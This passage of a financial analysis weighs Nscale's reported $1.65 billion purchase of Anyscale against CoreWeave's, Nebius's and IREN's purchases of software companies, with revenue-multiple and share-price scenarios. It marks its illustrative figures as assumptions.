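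Nscale has published no test of its own. A gain like Nvidia's 13% on 10,000 GPUs, rented at a fixed $3 an hour each, would be worth about $30 million a year to the customers.

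## What followed when other GPU clouds bought software companies

Nscale hasn't yet combined Anyscale's software with its machines, so the closest evidence of how that might go comes from other GPU clouds that bought software companies. CoreWeave completed its purchase of Weights & Biases in May 2025. A year later, Nebius and IREN agreed to buy software companies within four days of each other. Only CoreWeave has owned its purchase long enough to have much to report. Its chief executive says customers of Weights & Biases signed GPU contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but the software's own revenue was too small to matter in CoreWeave's accounts.

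### How different software attracts customers

The Next Web reports that Bathurst, Nscale's head of product, told Bloomberg in July that "everyone's wanting to move up the stack". But the software these companies bought does quite different jobs.

Weights & Biases makes software for tracking experiments. A team training a model may try hundreds of combinations of settings. A developer adds a few lines to the training program, which then sends the settings, the model's error at each step and the GPUs' activity to a website where the team can compare its attempts. After a year or two, the team has a long record there that it doesn't want to lose. However, the software only monitors the job and doesn't control where the job runs. Its owner can use it to reach teams that train models, but still has to persuade them to rent its GPUs.

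Nebius bought Eigen AI, whose software speeds up inference. Customers who buy tokens may never hear of the software and may notice only lower prices or faster replies. Nebius can profit from it without signing new customers, because each GPU produces more tokens to sell.

Mirantis, which IREN bought, and Anyscale both make software that assigns work to machines, so an owner of either company could make its own GPUs the easiest ones for customers to rent. But Mirantis sells mainly to people who run data centres and company clouds, while Anyscale sells to people who write AI programs. Mirantis's products therefore have more in common with the managed Kubernetes that Nscale already offers than with Ray.

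### CoreWeave and Weights & Biases

CoreWeave announced this purchase in March 2025 and completed it on 5 May. The announcement came a few weeks before CoreWeave listed its shares, so the company was at much the same stage as Nscale is now. The price was $1,029 million, according to CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US regulator. CoreWeave paid $96 million of that in cash and nearly all the rest in shares. The Information had reported a price of about $1.7 billion in March. A leaked price can evidently differ greatly from the one in the accounts, especially when the buyer pays in shares that don't yet trade.

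In accounting for its purchase of Weights & Biases, CoreWeave valued the technology at $162 million, the relationships with existing customers at $36 million and the name at $10 million. It recorded $793 million, or 77% of the price, as goodwill, the part that a buyer can't assign to any separate asset. CoreWeave attributes the goodwill mainly to the workforce and to the gains it expected from combining the two companies' technology. These estimates suggest that it paid mostly for the workforce and those expected gains. Anyscale's price may well divide in a similar way, since its best-known technology is free.

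CoreWeave wanted tools for developers who train models and build AI applications, and it got some quickly. In the shareholder letter in CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, chief executive Michael Intrator writes that the two teams had launched an inference service and a set of tools for building and running AI agents. Nscale could reasonably hope for something similar within a year of closing the deal.

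Weights & Biases records training runs wherever they take place, and CoreWeave still offers it to customers of other clouds. Nobody outside CoreWeave seems to know how many of those customers have renewed or left. A team that distrusted the new owner could switch to a free tracker such as MLflow, but it would have to move its old records or do without them.

The best evidence in favour of the deal comes from Intrator, who said that customers of Weights & Biases signed contracts with CoreWeave's cloud worth "hundreds of millions" in total in the second half of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025*. If the total was $500 million and CoreWeave keeps a fifth of it after direct costs, it would earn $100 million from six months of selling, about a tenth of the purchase price. A few more years at that rate of sales would make the purchase look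 good.

Some of those customers would probably have come to CoreWeave anyway. AI companies were short of GPUs, and CoreWeave was one of the few suppliers with large numbers of them. By August 2026 its near-term capacity was practically sold out and several customers wanted each new GPU, according to Futurum's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* (2026). CoreWeave had raised its prices by about 25% in July. Customers who came through the software therefore mostly took GPUs that CoreWeave would have rented to someone else.

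The contracts were also small for a company of CoreWeave's size. Its backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to deliver, grew from $15 billion to $66.8 billion during 2025. Even $900 million from customers of Weights & Biases would be less than 2% of that growth.

Like CoreWeave at the start of 2025, Nscale depends on very few customers. A single customer then accounted for 85% of CoreWeave's backlog, but by the end of the year none accounted for more than 35%. The software CoreWeave bought can't have caused much of this change, because its customers' contracts were too small. CoreWeave must have achieved it mainly by signing other very large customers. The software may have increased the number of customers more than the value of the backlog. The number of customers that had committed at least $1 million to CoreWeave's cloud rose by about 150%.

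#### Revenue and staff

CoreWeave says the results of Weights & Biases since the purchase are "not material" to its accounts, and that earlier results wouldn't have been either. Accountants often use 5% as a rough threshold for materiality. CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 was $1.9 billion, so by that rule Weights & Biases had revenue of less than about $95 million a year. When the deal closed, its customers had already paid $25 million for service it had yet to provide.

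Investors can't track the software's revenue from year to year because CoreWeave reports its whole business as one segment. They can't learn much from goodwill either. A company has to write down goodwill if the business it belongs to loses enough value, and CoreWeave made no write-down in 2025. But CoreWeave tests the value of the company as a whole, so Weights & Biases could do badly without causing a write-down.

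CoreWeave showed clearer signs of software revenue in 2026. Futurum reports that the annual value of signed orders for CoreWeave's managed inference service rose from $1 million to more than $100 million within a few months of its launch. Grammarly and You.com use the service for live products. CoreWeave can also run it on older GPUs whose original contracts have ended.

That is fast growth, but $100 million is only about 1% of CoreWeave's annualized revenue for April to June 2026. The figure covers GPUs as well as software, and it counts orders, some of which CoreWeave hadn't yet delivered. Weights & Biases staff worked on the 2025 inference service, but it isn't clear how much they contributed to this growth.

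CoreWeave arranged share awards worth $123 million to keep the staff of Weights & Biases, and counted $33 million of that as part of the price. Some employees received shares that CoreWeave can take back if they leave too soon. This is a sensible precaution when most of the price is for the workforce. Nscale has announced nothing similar for Anyscale. No figures are available for how many Weights & Biases employees have stayed.

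Owning software has not protected CoreWeave from worries about its debt. Its revenue for July to September 2026 was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier, but it lost $709 million. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company's shares had fallen by more than 40% in about a month and that some of its bonds yielded over 16%. Lenders were asking about construction and repayment, as they are at Nscale, and a developer tool has little bearing on either.

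### Nebius and Eigen AI

Nebius, a Dutch company that grew out of the Russian internet firm Yandex, announced on 1 May 2026 that it would buy Eigen AI for about $643 million. Nebius disclosed the price itself, so the figure is more certain than the one for Anyscale. Bloomberg's *Cloud Provider Nebius Agrees to Buy AI Startup for $643 Million* (2026) gives the terms as about $98 million in cash and 3.8 million Nebius shares. Nebius valued the shares at their average price over the previous 30 days, about $143 each.

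Nebius's purchase of Eigen AI was partly a way to hire a team. Eigen had 20 employees, so the $643 million price came to about $32 million per employee. The founders came from an MIT laboratory known for making AI models smaller and faster. They are setting up a new Nebius office in San Francisco, according to Techzine's *Nebius acquires Eigen AI for $643 million*.

Nebius wanted Eigen for Token Factory, its service for running open models. Customers can choose from more than a dozen models without managing GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nebius acquires AI model optimization startup Eigen AI for $643M* (2026). Nebius expected Eigen's methods to produce more tokens from the same hardware and lower the cost per token.

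One of those methods is quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. A model with 30 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes, and the GPU has to read all of it to write one token. At 3,000 gigabytes a second, that takes 20 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 50 tokens a second. At half a byte per parameter, the model shrinks to 15 gigabytes, each reading takes 5 milliseconds, and the limit rises to 200 tokens a second. The gain is usually smaller when the GPU serves many users together, because it reads the parameters once for all of them and spends more of its time on arithmetic. Rounding the numbers can also make the answers worse, so much of the skill is in choosing which ones to round.

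Such a purchase could pay for itself by getting more tokens from each GPU. As a rough calculation, suppose a GPU in Token Factory earns $5 an hour from tokens, and Eigen's methods let it produce 30% more. If customers buy the extra tokens at the same price, the GPU earns another $1.50 an hour, or about $13,000 a year. Nebius would need about 12,000 such GPUs running for four years to recover $643 million. That seems possible for a large GPU cloud. But researchers publish many of these methods, and free programs such as vLLM already include some of them, so competitors could catch up and push prices down well before the four years end.

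Neutrality matters little in this case because Nebius bought Eigen to improve its own service, and a company with 20 employees probably had few customers to lose. Nebius told Eigen's customers only that they would gain access to its infrastructure and platform. Anyscale is in a very different position because its customers already run its software on other clouds.

Nebius expected to close the purchase within weeks. *Nebius acquires Eigen AI*, a notice from Nebius's law firm, Paul, Weiss, describes it simply as an acquisition, so it has probably closed. Even so, Nebius could have reported only one full quarter with Eigen by early December. Any rise in its revenue could also come more from its autumn price increases than from Eigen. A better test would compare how many tokens the same model produces on the same GPU before and after Eigen's changes.

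### IREN and Mirantis

IREN is an Australian company that, like Nscale's forerunner, mined cryptocurrency before it turned to AI. On 5 May 2026, IREN (2026) announced that it would buy Mirantis, an American company that sells software and support for running clouds. The price, all in IREN shares, was about $625 million at signing, according to *IREN $625 million acquisition of Mirantis*, a notice from IREN's lawyers, Davis Polk.

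Mirantis has operated for more than a decade and served over 1,500 companies. Its newest product, k0rdent AI, manages AI machines whether customers use them directly, divide them into virtual machines or run Kubernetes on them. A GPU cloud uses this kind of software to prepare a machine for a new customer, check that it is working and help the support staff when it isn't.

IREN gave a more modest reason for its purchase than Nscale did. It said that as its cloud grew, it needed to set up machines reliably, monitor them and support customers. Mirantis could help IREN run its own cloud better even if none of the 1,500 companies ever rented an IREN GPU. Nscale has less to gain in this way because it already has managed services.

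IREN's plans for Mirantis resemble Nscale's promises about Anyscale. Morgan Lewis (2026), which advised Mirantis, said the company would probably operate as a standalone subsidiary, serving its existing customers while also helping IREN. IREN's *From Electrons to AI* (2026) repeats that expectation. A separate subsidiary can reassure customers who use other suppliers' machines, but IREN said only that it expects this arrangement and could change it later.

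Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Mirantis in Completed Acquisition by IREN* (2026) announced the deal's completion in August, about three months after the agreement. Four months after its own agreement, Nscale had not announced a closing, though it was still within its timetable. A foreign GPU cloud can evidently get approval to buy an American software company in less than four months.

Mirantis may be the first of these purchases to visibly affect the buyer's revenue. ChainCatcher's *IREN acquires Mirantis for $625 million in an all-stock deal* cites analysts who put the price at four to five times Mirantis's revenue, which implies $125 million to $156 million a year. This is weak evidence, because the analysts are unnamed and ChainCatcher mainly covers cryptocurrency. If they are right, though, that would be a large addition for IREN, whose revenue was about $500 million in the year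 to June 2025. Much of Mirantis's revenue probably comes from support contracts, which need more staff than software and so are less profitable.

IREN's first full quarter with Mirantis will probably be October to December 2026, and it will report the results in early 2027. Those results should give a better idea of whether customers stay with a software company after a GPU cloud buys it, particularly if IREN reports how many renewed.

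### Smaller purchases and those by chip makers

CoreWeave bought several smaller companies in 2025, including OpenPipe, Marimo and Monolith AI. OpenPipe helps developers train AI agents with reinforcement learning, and Intrator credits it with bringing this training to CoreWeave's customers. Marimo makes an open-source notebook, a document that combines Python code with its results. Monolith AI helps engineers run fewer physical tests, for example on car parts, by predicting the results.

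CoreWeave doesn't give separate prices for these companies. It reports $348 million for all its smaller purchases that year: $81 million in cash, $80 million in shares, $167 million in notes the sellers could convert into shares, and $20 million for payments that depend on later events. It also set aside $76 million in share awards to keep important employees.

| Buyer | Company bought | Date | Price | What the software does |
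|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Weights & Biases | Completed May 2025 | $1,029m | Tracks experiments |
| CoreWeave | OpenPipe | 2025 | Part of $348m | Trains AI agents |
| CoreWeave | Marimo | 2025 | Part of $348m | Notebook for writing Python |
| CoreWeave | Monolith AI | 2025 | Part of $348m | Predicts engineering tests |
| Nebius | Eigen AI | Agreed May 2026 | About $643m | Speeds up inference |
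| IREN | Mirantis | Agreed May 2026 | About $625m | Runs clouds and assigns machines |
| Nscale | Anyscale | Agreed July 2026 | $1.65bn (reported) | Divides AI programs among machines |
| Nvidia | Run:ai | Completed December 2024 | $700m (reported) | Shares GPUs among teams |
| Qualcomm | Modular | July 2026 | – | Adapts AI programs to different chips |

*The $348 million is CoreWeave's total for all its smaller purchases in 2025.*

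Chip makers and GPU clouds buy software companies for different reasons. Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides a Kubernetes cluster's GPUs among teams, and later released part of that software as the free KAI Scheduler. Nvidia sells GPUs to almost every cloud, so software that makes them easier to use helps its sales wherever the customer runs it. A GPU cloud gains far less from free software because it earns rent only on its own machines. Nvidia's experience with Run:ai therefore gives little support to the idea that Nscale can profit from keeping Anyscale neutral.

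Qualcomm's chips have a small share of the AI data-centre market, and developers write most AI software for Nvidia's chips. Modular's compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip, supports chips from several makers. Qualcomm presumably hopes the compiler will make it easier to move AI programs to its own chips. Qualcomm also has good reason to keep supporting Nvidia's, because developers are more likely to adopt a tool that works on the chips they already have.

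### GPU clouds that wrote their own software

GPU clouds also write their own software. CoreWeave wrote Mission Control, which sets up machines, schedules jobs and monitors them. It also wrote a system that runs Slurm on Kubernetes, so researchers can submit jobs the way they are used to while CoreWeave manages the machines with newer tools. Nebius had already built Token Factory when it bought Eigen to improve that product.

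Constellation Research reports that about 80% of CoreWeave customers who pay at least $1 million a year use at least one of the company's own storage products. Storage is easy for a GPU cloud to sell because a training job needs its data close to the GPUs. Customers don't have the same reason to get an experiment tracker or Ray from the company that owns the machines.

CoreWeave kept spending on other software while it was acquiring companies in 2025. The software it lists among its property and equipment, before depreciation, grew from $140 million to $802 million that year. This includes programs it bought or adapted as well as those it wrote. The increase was nearly four times the $177 million in cash that CoreWeave paid for all its acquisitions that year. Nscale will probably also need to keep spending on its own software after it has paid for Anyscale.

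CoreWeave now plans to sell its in-house software for use outside its own data centres. Its forecasts left out revenue from these sales, so it may not have expected much soon. If the plan works, CoreWeave will face the same choice as Nscale between serving other clouds fairly and favouring its own.

### What carries over to Anyscale

Patience compares the Nscale deal with CoreWeave's and IREN's, and sees all three as part of a general move from competing on GPU prices to selling software with the GPUs. CoreWeave's purchase of Weights & Biases is the closer match, because Weights & Biases and Anyscale both sell to AI developers, work on any cloud and had a buyer that was about to list its shares. If Anyscale follows the same course as Weights & Biases, its own revenue will matter less to Nscale than the GPU contracts its customers sign.

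CoreWeave, however, had far more GPUs to sell than Nscale does. At the end of 2024, a few months before it bought Weights & Biases, CoreWeave was running 32 data centres with about 360 megawatts of power. A year later it had 43 data centres and more than 850 megawatts. Its sales staff could therefore offer new customers GPUs almost at once. Nscale has few GPUs to spare, so Anyscale's customers might find few to rent even if they are just as willing to rent from the new owner.

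Futurum lists Runway, an Anyscale customer, and Periodic Labs, which relies on Ray, among the companies that expanded their business with CoreWeave in the second quarter of 2026. Owning Anyscale would not guarantee that Nscale could rent GPUs to either company.

Anyscale's revenue is more likely to be visible in Nscale's accounts than Weights & Biases' revenue is in CoreWeave's, because Nscale is still much smaller than CoreWeave. But Nscale could combine Anyscale's revenue with its GPU rental revenue, as CoreWeave does with Weights & Biases, and investors would then have to rely on what Nscale's executives chose to disclose.

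The three earlier buyers paid mainly in shares, which made up about 91% of the price for Weights & Biases, 85% for Eigen and all of it for Mirantis. This saved their cash for chips and buildings. Nscale has the same reason to pay in shares, but Nebius and IREN shares traded every day, so the sellers could see their market price. Anyscale's owners would have to accept an estimate of Nscale's value, and in late 2026 investors and Nscale disagreed about that value by more than $10 billion.

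The three cases offer almost no evidence on whether customers of other clouds stay with a software company after a purchase like this. No renewal figures are available for Weights & Biases, Eigen had few customers to lose, and IREN has owned Mirantis only since the summer. Customers who object to a sale may also stay until their contracts run out, and large companies often sign software contracts for a year or more.

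The shortage of GPUs also makes the successes hard to interpret. CoreWeave was growing quickly before it bought any of these companies, and it could rent out all its machines in 2026 with or without them. To measure the effect of Weights & Biases, CoreWeave would have to compare the software's users with similar companies that didn't use it, and report how many in each group became cloud customers. Repeating that comparison when GPUs were plentiful would give a much better indication of Nscale's prospects than the contract total Intrator gave for 2025.

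## Whether $1.65 billion was a reasonable price

The $1.65 billion figure still has only one known source, which Bloomberg did not name. Some later coverage states the figure as fact. For example, *Nscale buys Anyscale to add AI workload software to cloud platform* gives it in the first sentence without a source.

A leaked price can be far from the actual price. If the reported $1.65 billion overstates the price by as much as press reports did for Weights & Biases, the actual price is about $1 billion.

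The firm figure for the price should appear in Nscale's listing documents or later accounts. US rules can also require a company that is listing its shares to publish audited accounts of a business it has agreed to buy. If the purchase hasn't closed, this generally applies when the business exceeds 50% of the buyer's size on one of several measures. For a buyer whose shares don't trade yet, one measure compares the price with the buyer's total assets. Anyscale would exceed 50% on that measure if Nscale had less than $3.3 billion in assets at the end of 2025. The prospectus may therefore include Anyscale's revenue as well as the price.

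### Cash or shares

Nscale probably couldn't have paid the whole price from its March funding round. Nscale said the $2 billion round included a SAFE, an agreement in which investors pay early in return for future shares. If this was the $433 million Nscale had already raised through a SAFE, the round brought in only about $1.57 billion of new money, slightly less than Anyscale's reported price.

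Nscale had more cash by the autumn. Investors bought $2.36 billion of its convertible notes in September, according to *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Nscale also has data centres to build, so it has good reason to pay at least partly in shares, as CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN did.

If the payment includes Nscale shares, the price depends on what those shares are worth. The two companies could agree on a fixed number of shares, in which case Anyscale's owners would gain or lose as Nscale's value changed. Or they could agree on a fixed dollar amount, and Nscale would issue more shares if its value fell.

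The table shows both arrangements for an all-share purchase. The last column assumes the companies fixed the number of shares using the March valuation of $14.6 billion.

| Value of Nscale | $1.65bn as a share of that value | Value of a fixed number of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $14.6bn (March funding round) | 11.3% | $1.65bn |
| $16bn (low end of investors' suggestions) | 10.3% | $1.81bn |
| $19bn (high end of investors' suggestions) | 8.7% | $2.15bn |
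| $30bn (low end of the reported target) | 5.5% | $3.39bn |
| $35bn (high end of the reported target) | 4.7% | $3.96bn |

*The last column is somewhat too high for the later valuations, because part of any increase since March comes from new money rather than a higher share price.*

If Nscale paid half the price in cash, Anyscale's owners would get $825 million regardless of Nscale's valuation. If Nscale were valued at $30 billion, their Nscale shares would be worth about $1.7 billion, for a total of roughly $2.5 billion.

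The real price could also be much lower than reported. Bloomberg's source may have counted the shares at the valuation Nscale hoped to reach when it listed, which Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York* puts at $35 billion. Shares worth $1.65 billion at that valuation would be worth $750 million to $900 million at the $16 billion to $19 billion that investors later suggested.

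According to Stanciuc, the September notes convert into shares at a double-digit percentage below the listing price, and the conversion price stops rising once Nscale's valuation passes $30 billion. With a 10% discount, investors would pay 90 cents for each dollar of shares at a $30 billion listing and about 77 cents at $35 billion. The conversion price also falls if Nscale lists at a lower price, so nobody has yet paid a price that values Nscale at $30 billion.

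Anyscale's owners might also have to wait to sell their Nscale shares. Rijo reports that nearly all of Nscale's shareholders are expected to sign agreements not to sell for 180 days, a common condition of a listing. If Nscale lists in March 2027 and the condition covers Anyscale's owners, they couldn't sell until about September, more than a year after they agreed to the deal. A seller would normally want a higher price to take that risk, so $1.65 billion in Nscale shares is less generous than $1.65 billion in cash.

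### What earlier investors paid

Anyscale announced four rounds of funding:

| Date | Amount raised |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | $20.6m |
| October 2020 | $40m |
| December 2021 | $100m |
| August 2022 | $99m |

These add up to $259 million, the total The Stack reported in July 2026, so Anyscale apparently sold no more shares to investors in the four years before the deal. It may not have needed to. If its 200 employees cost an average of $300,000 each, or $60 million a year in total, the $199 million from the last two rounds would have lasted a little over three years. Revenue from customers probably also covered a good part of its costs by 2026.

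The December 2021 round valued Anyscale at a reported $1 billion, its last known private valuation. The sale price is 65% higher, but some of that increase came from the $99 million Anyscale raised in 2022. If those investors paid the same price per share as the December 2021 round, each share gained about 50%, or 9% a year from the end of 2021. New shares for employees would reduce this further.

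That is a modest return for investors in a risky young company, though better than many start-ups managed after 2021, when low interest rates had pushed technology valuations very high. Anyscale's business also changed a great deal after the 2021 investment, when few companies yet needed its product. By the time Nscale agreed to buy it, an AI boom was under way.

### Three simple ratios

The reported price is about 6.4 times the money Anyscale had raised. The investors' return is lower because the founders and staff own part of the company. If outside investors owned 60%, for example, they would receive $990 million, or 3.8 times what they put in. The ratio is also a poor measure of value, because a company that spends carefully will have a higher ratio than an equally valuable one that doesn't.

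The price is $8.25 million per employee, about a quarter of what Nebius agreed to pay per employee for Eigen AI. This comparison may make Anyscale look cheaper than it is, because most of Eigen's small staff were presumably the specialists Nebius wanted, whereas Anyscale's 200 employees include sales and support staff. If Nscale mainly wanted 40 of the engineers, the price would be about $41 million per engineer, including the platform and customers.

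The price is also 11% of Nscale's March valuation. If Nscale paid only in new shares at that valuation, Anyscale's owners would hold about 10% of the combined company. If Anyscale has revenue of $100 million a year, it would bring in 26% of the combined revenue at Nscale's revenue rate for the first half of 2026. Getting that for 10% of the shares looks like a good trade for Nscale. At Nscale's rate for July to September, Anyscale would bring in only 13%, and that percentage will keep falling if Nscale completes its data centres.

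### The price compared with revenue

Buyers of software companies usually compare the price with annual revenue. Anyscale's revenue isn't public, so the revenue levels below are assumptions. The gross margin of 70% is also an assumption, and means Anyscale keeps 70 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of the service.

| Assumed annual revenue | Price as a multiple of revenue | Gross profit a year | Years of gross profit to equal the price |
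|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | 33 | $35m | 47 |
| $100m | 16.5 | $70m | 24 |
| $200m | 8.3 | $140m | 12 |

Even the last row makes the deal look better than it is, because it doesn't subtract staff costs from gross profit. With staff costs of $60 million, a company with revenue of $100 million would have only $10 million of gross profit left. Nscale could justify the price from software profits only if Anyscale grew several times larger.

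The other deals offer rough comparisons. The closer match is Weights & Biases, for which CoreWeave paid at least 11 times annual revenue if that revenue was below $95 million. Unnamed analysts put the price of Mirantis at four to five times revenue. Anyscale would need annual revenue of up to about $150 million to match the Weights & Biases multiple, or $330 million to $410 million to match the Mirantis one.

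Nscale's own shares were far more expensive on this measure. The March round valued it at about 440 times its 2025 revenue of $33 million. Investors were paying for contracts it had yet to deliver, so the multiple is a poor guide to what Anyscale is worth. But at that valuation, Nscale could buy another company with relatively few of its shares.

### Why one quarter's growth doesn't settle it

Anyscale's 70% growth in one quarter could make almost any of these multiples look reasonable. At that rate, if its revenue started at, for example, $10 million, it would have risen to $17 million in that quarter.

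| What happens next | Revenue in the following year | Price as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows 70% every quarter | $304m | 5 |
| Growth slows to 10% a quarter | $87m | 19 |
| $5m of the $17m was a one-off job, and the rest grows 10% a quarter | $61m | 27 |

*All the revenue figures are invented.*

All three cases have the same starting point, but the last multiple is five times the first. Growth of 70% a quarter is very hard to sustain because each increase has to be larger than the last. In the first case, Anyscale would have to add $7 million of quarterly revenue in the quarter it reported and $58 million in the same quarter a year later. The GPU shortage might also prevent customers from expanding that fast.

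Anyscale's record quarter might also have followed an unusually weak one. Results from four or more consecutive quarters would show much more clearly whether demand had really changed.

### The case that Nscale paid too much

Nscale could have offered Anyscale's software through a partnership, as CoreWeave and Nebius did. The price therefore has to be justified by what a partnership wouldn't provide: control over the engineers and the private Runtime, Anyscale's profits from other clouds, and the assurance that no competitor could buy Anyscale.

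The price is also high for a company with Nscale's other commitments. It is 60% more than CoreWeave paid for Weights & Biases, and CoreWeave already had annual revenue of $1.9 billion. Nscale's 2025 revenue was less than 2% of that. If Nscale pays in cash, it could end up borrowing at high interest rates to replace the money it spent on software.

The coming share listing may have made Nscale more willing to pay, though nothing public shows that this was a motive. A company that owns software can present itself to investors as more than a GPU rental business. If buying Anyscale raised a $35 billion valuation by 5%, the $1.75 billion gain would exceed the price even before the software brought in any customers. At a valuation of $17.5 billion, the increase would have to be more than 9% to cover the price. Investors might accept the higher valuation at first, but they would lower it if the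 software brought in few customers.

### The case that the price was fair

Nscale bought both a team and a customer base, and would have found either hard to build itself. Patience calls the wave of purchases by GPU clouds a "land grab". Only a few independent companies have Anyscale's experience of running AI jobs on thousands of GPUs, so a buyer that waited might have found none for sale. Anyscale's owners could also have kept the company and hoped for a higher price, particularly after its best quarter, so few of them would have sold for the 2021 valuation.

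The purchase could pay off through GPU rental even if the software earned nothing. If Nscale kept 20 cents of each dollar of GPU revenue after direct costs, it would need $8.25 billion of extra contracts to recover the $1.65 billion. That is less than a fifth of the Anthropic contract, or two to three times the size of Figure's. One Anyscale customer that grew into a very large AI company could supply much of that revenue.

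However, CoreWeave's experience suggests this would be slow. If Weights & Biases customers signed about $500 million of contracts in six months, Nscale would need more than eight years at the same pace, and it has fewer GPUs to offer.

Based on the available figures, the price is easier to justify as a payment in shares than in cash. It is also easier to justify as a way to win GPU customers than as an investment in software profits. The price isn't obviously out of line with other deals, partly because little is known about Anyscale's accounts.

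### The figures that would decide

Whether the price was reasonable depends mostly on Anyscale's revenue over the past four quarters and how much of it came from software rather than rented GPUs. If revenue was $150 million, mostly from software, the price relative to revenue would be similar to that of Weights & Biases. If it was less than $50 million, Nscale would be relying almost entirely on future growth or GPU contracts to justify the price. The split matters because $100 million of software revenue at a 70% margin would leave $70 million, but if half of that revenue came from reselling GPUs at a 10% margin, only $40 million would be left.

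According to BTW Media, Anyscale hasn't disclosed how many of its customers renew, which would show whether its growth is likely to last. A useful measure is how much last year's customers spend this year. If customers who spent $100 million last year spend $130 million this year, Anyscale can grow by 30% without new customers. If they spend $80 million, it has to replace a fifth of its revenue to keep the total level. Either figure would be less reliable if one customer accounted for a large share of the spending.

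Nscale's accounts should separate cash, shares and any awards that staff receive only if they stay. A reported price can include such awards, although accountants treat much of that money as pay for future work. The number of shares and the value Nscale assigned to each would show whether $1.65 billion was a realistic measure of the cost.

Nscale could also report how many GPU contracts it signs with Anyscale's customers and how many of those customers had been negotiating with Nscale before July 2026.
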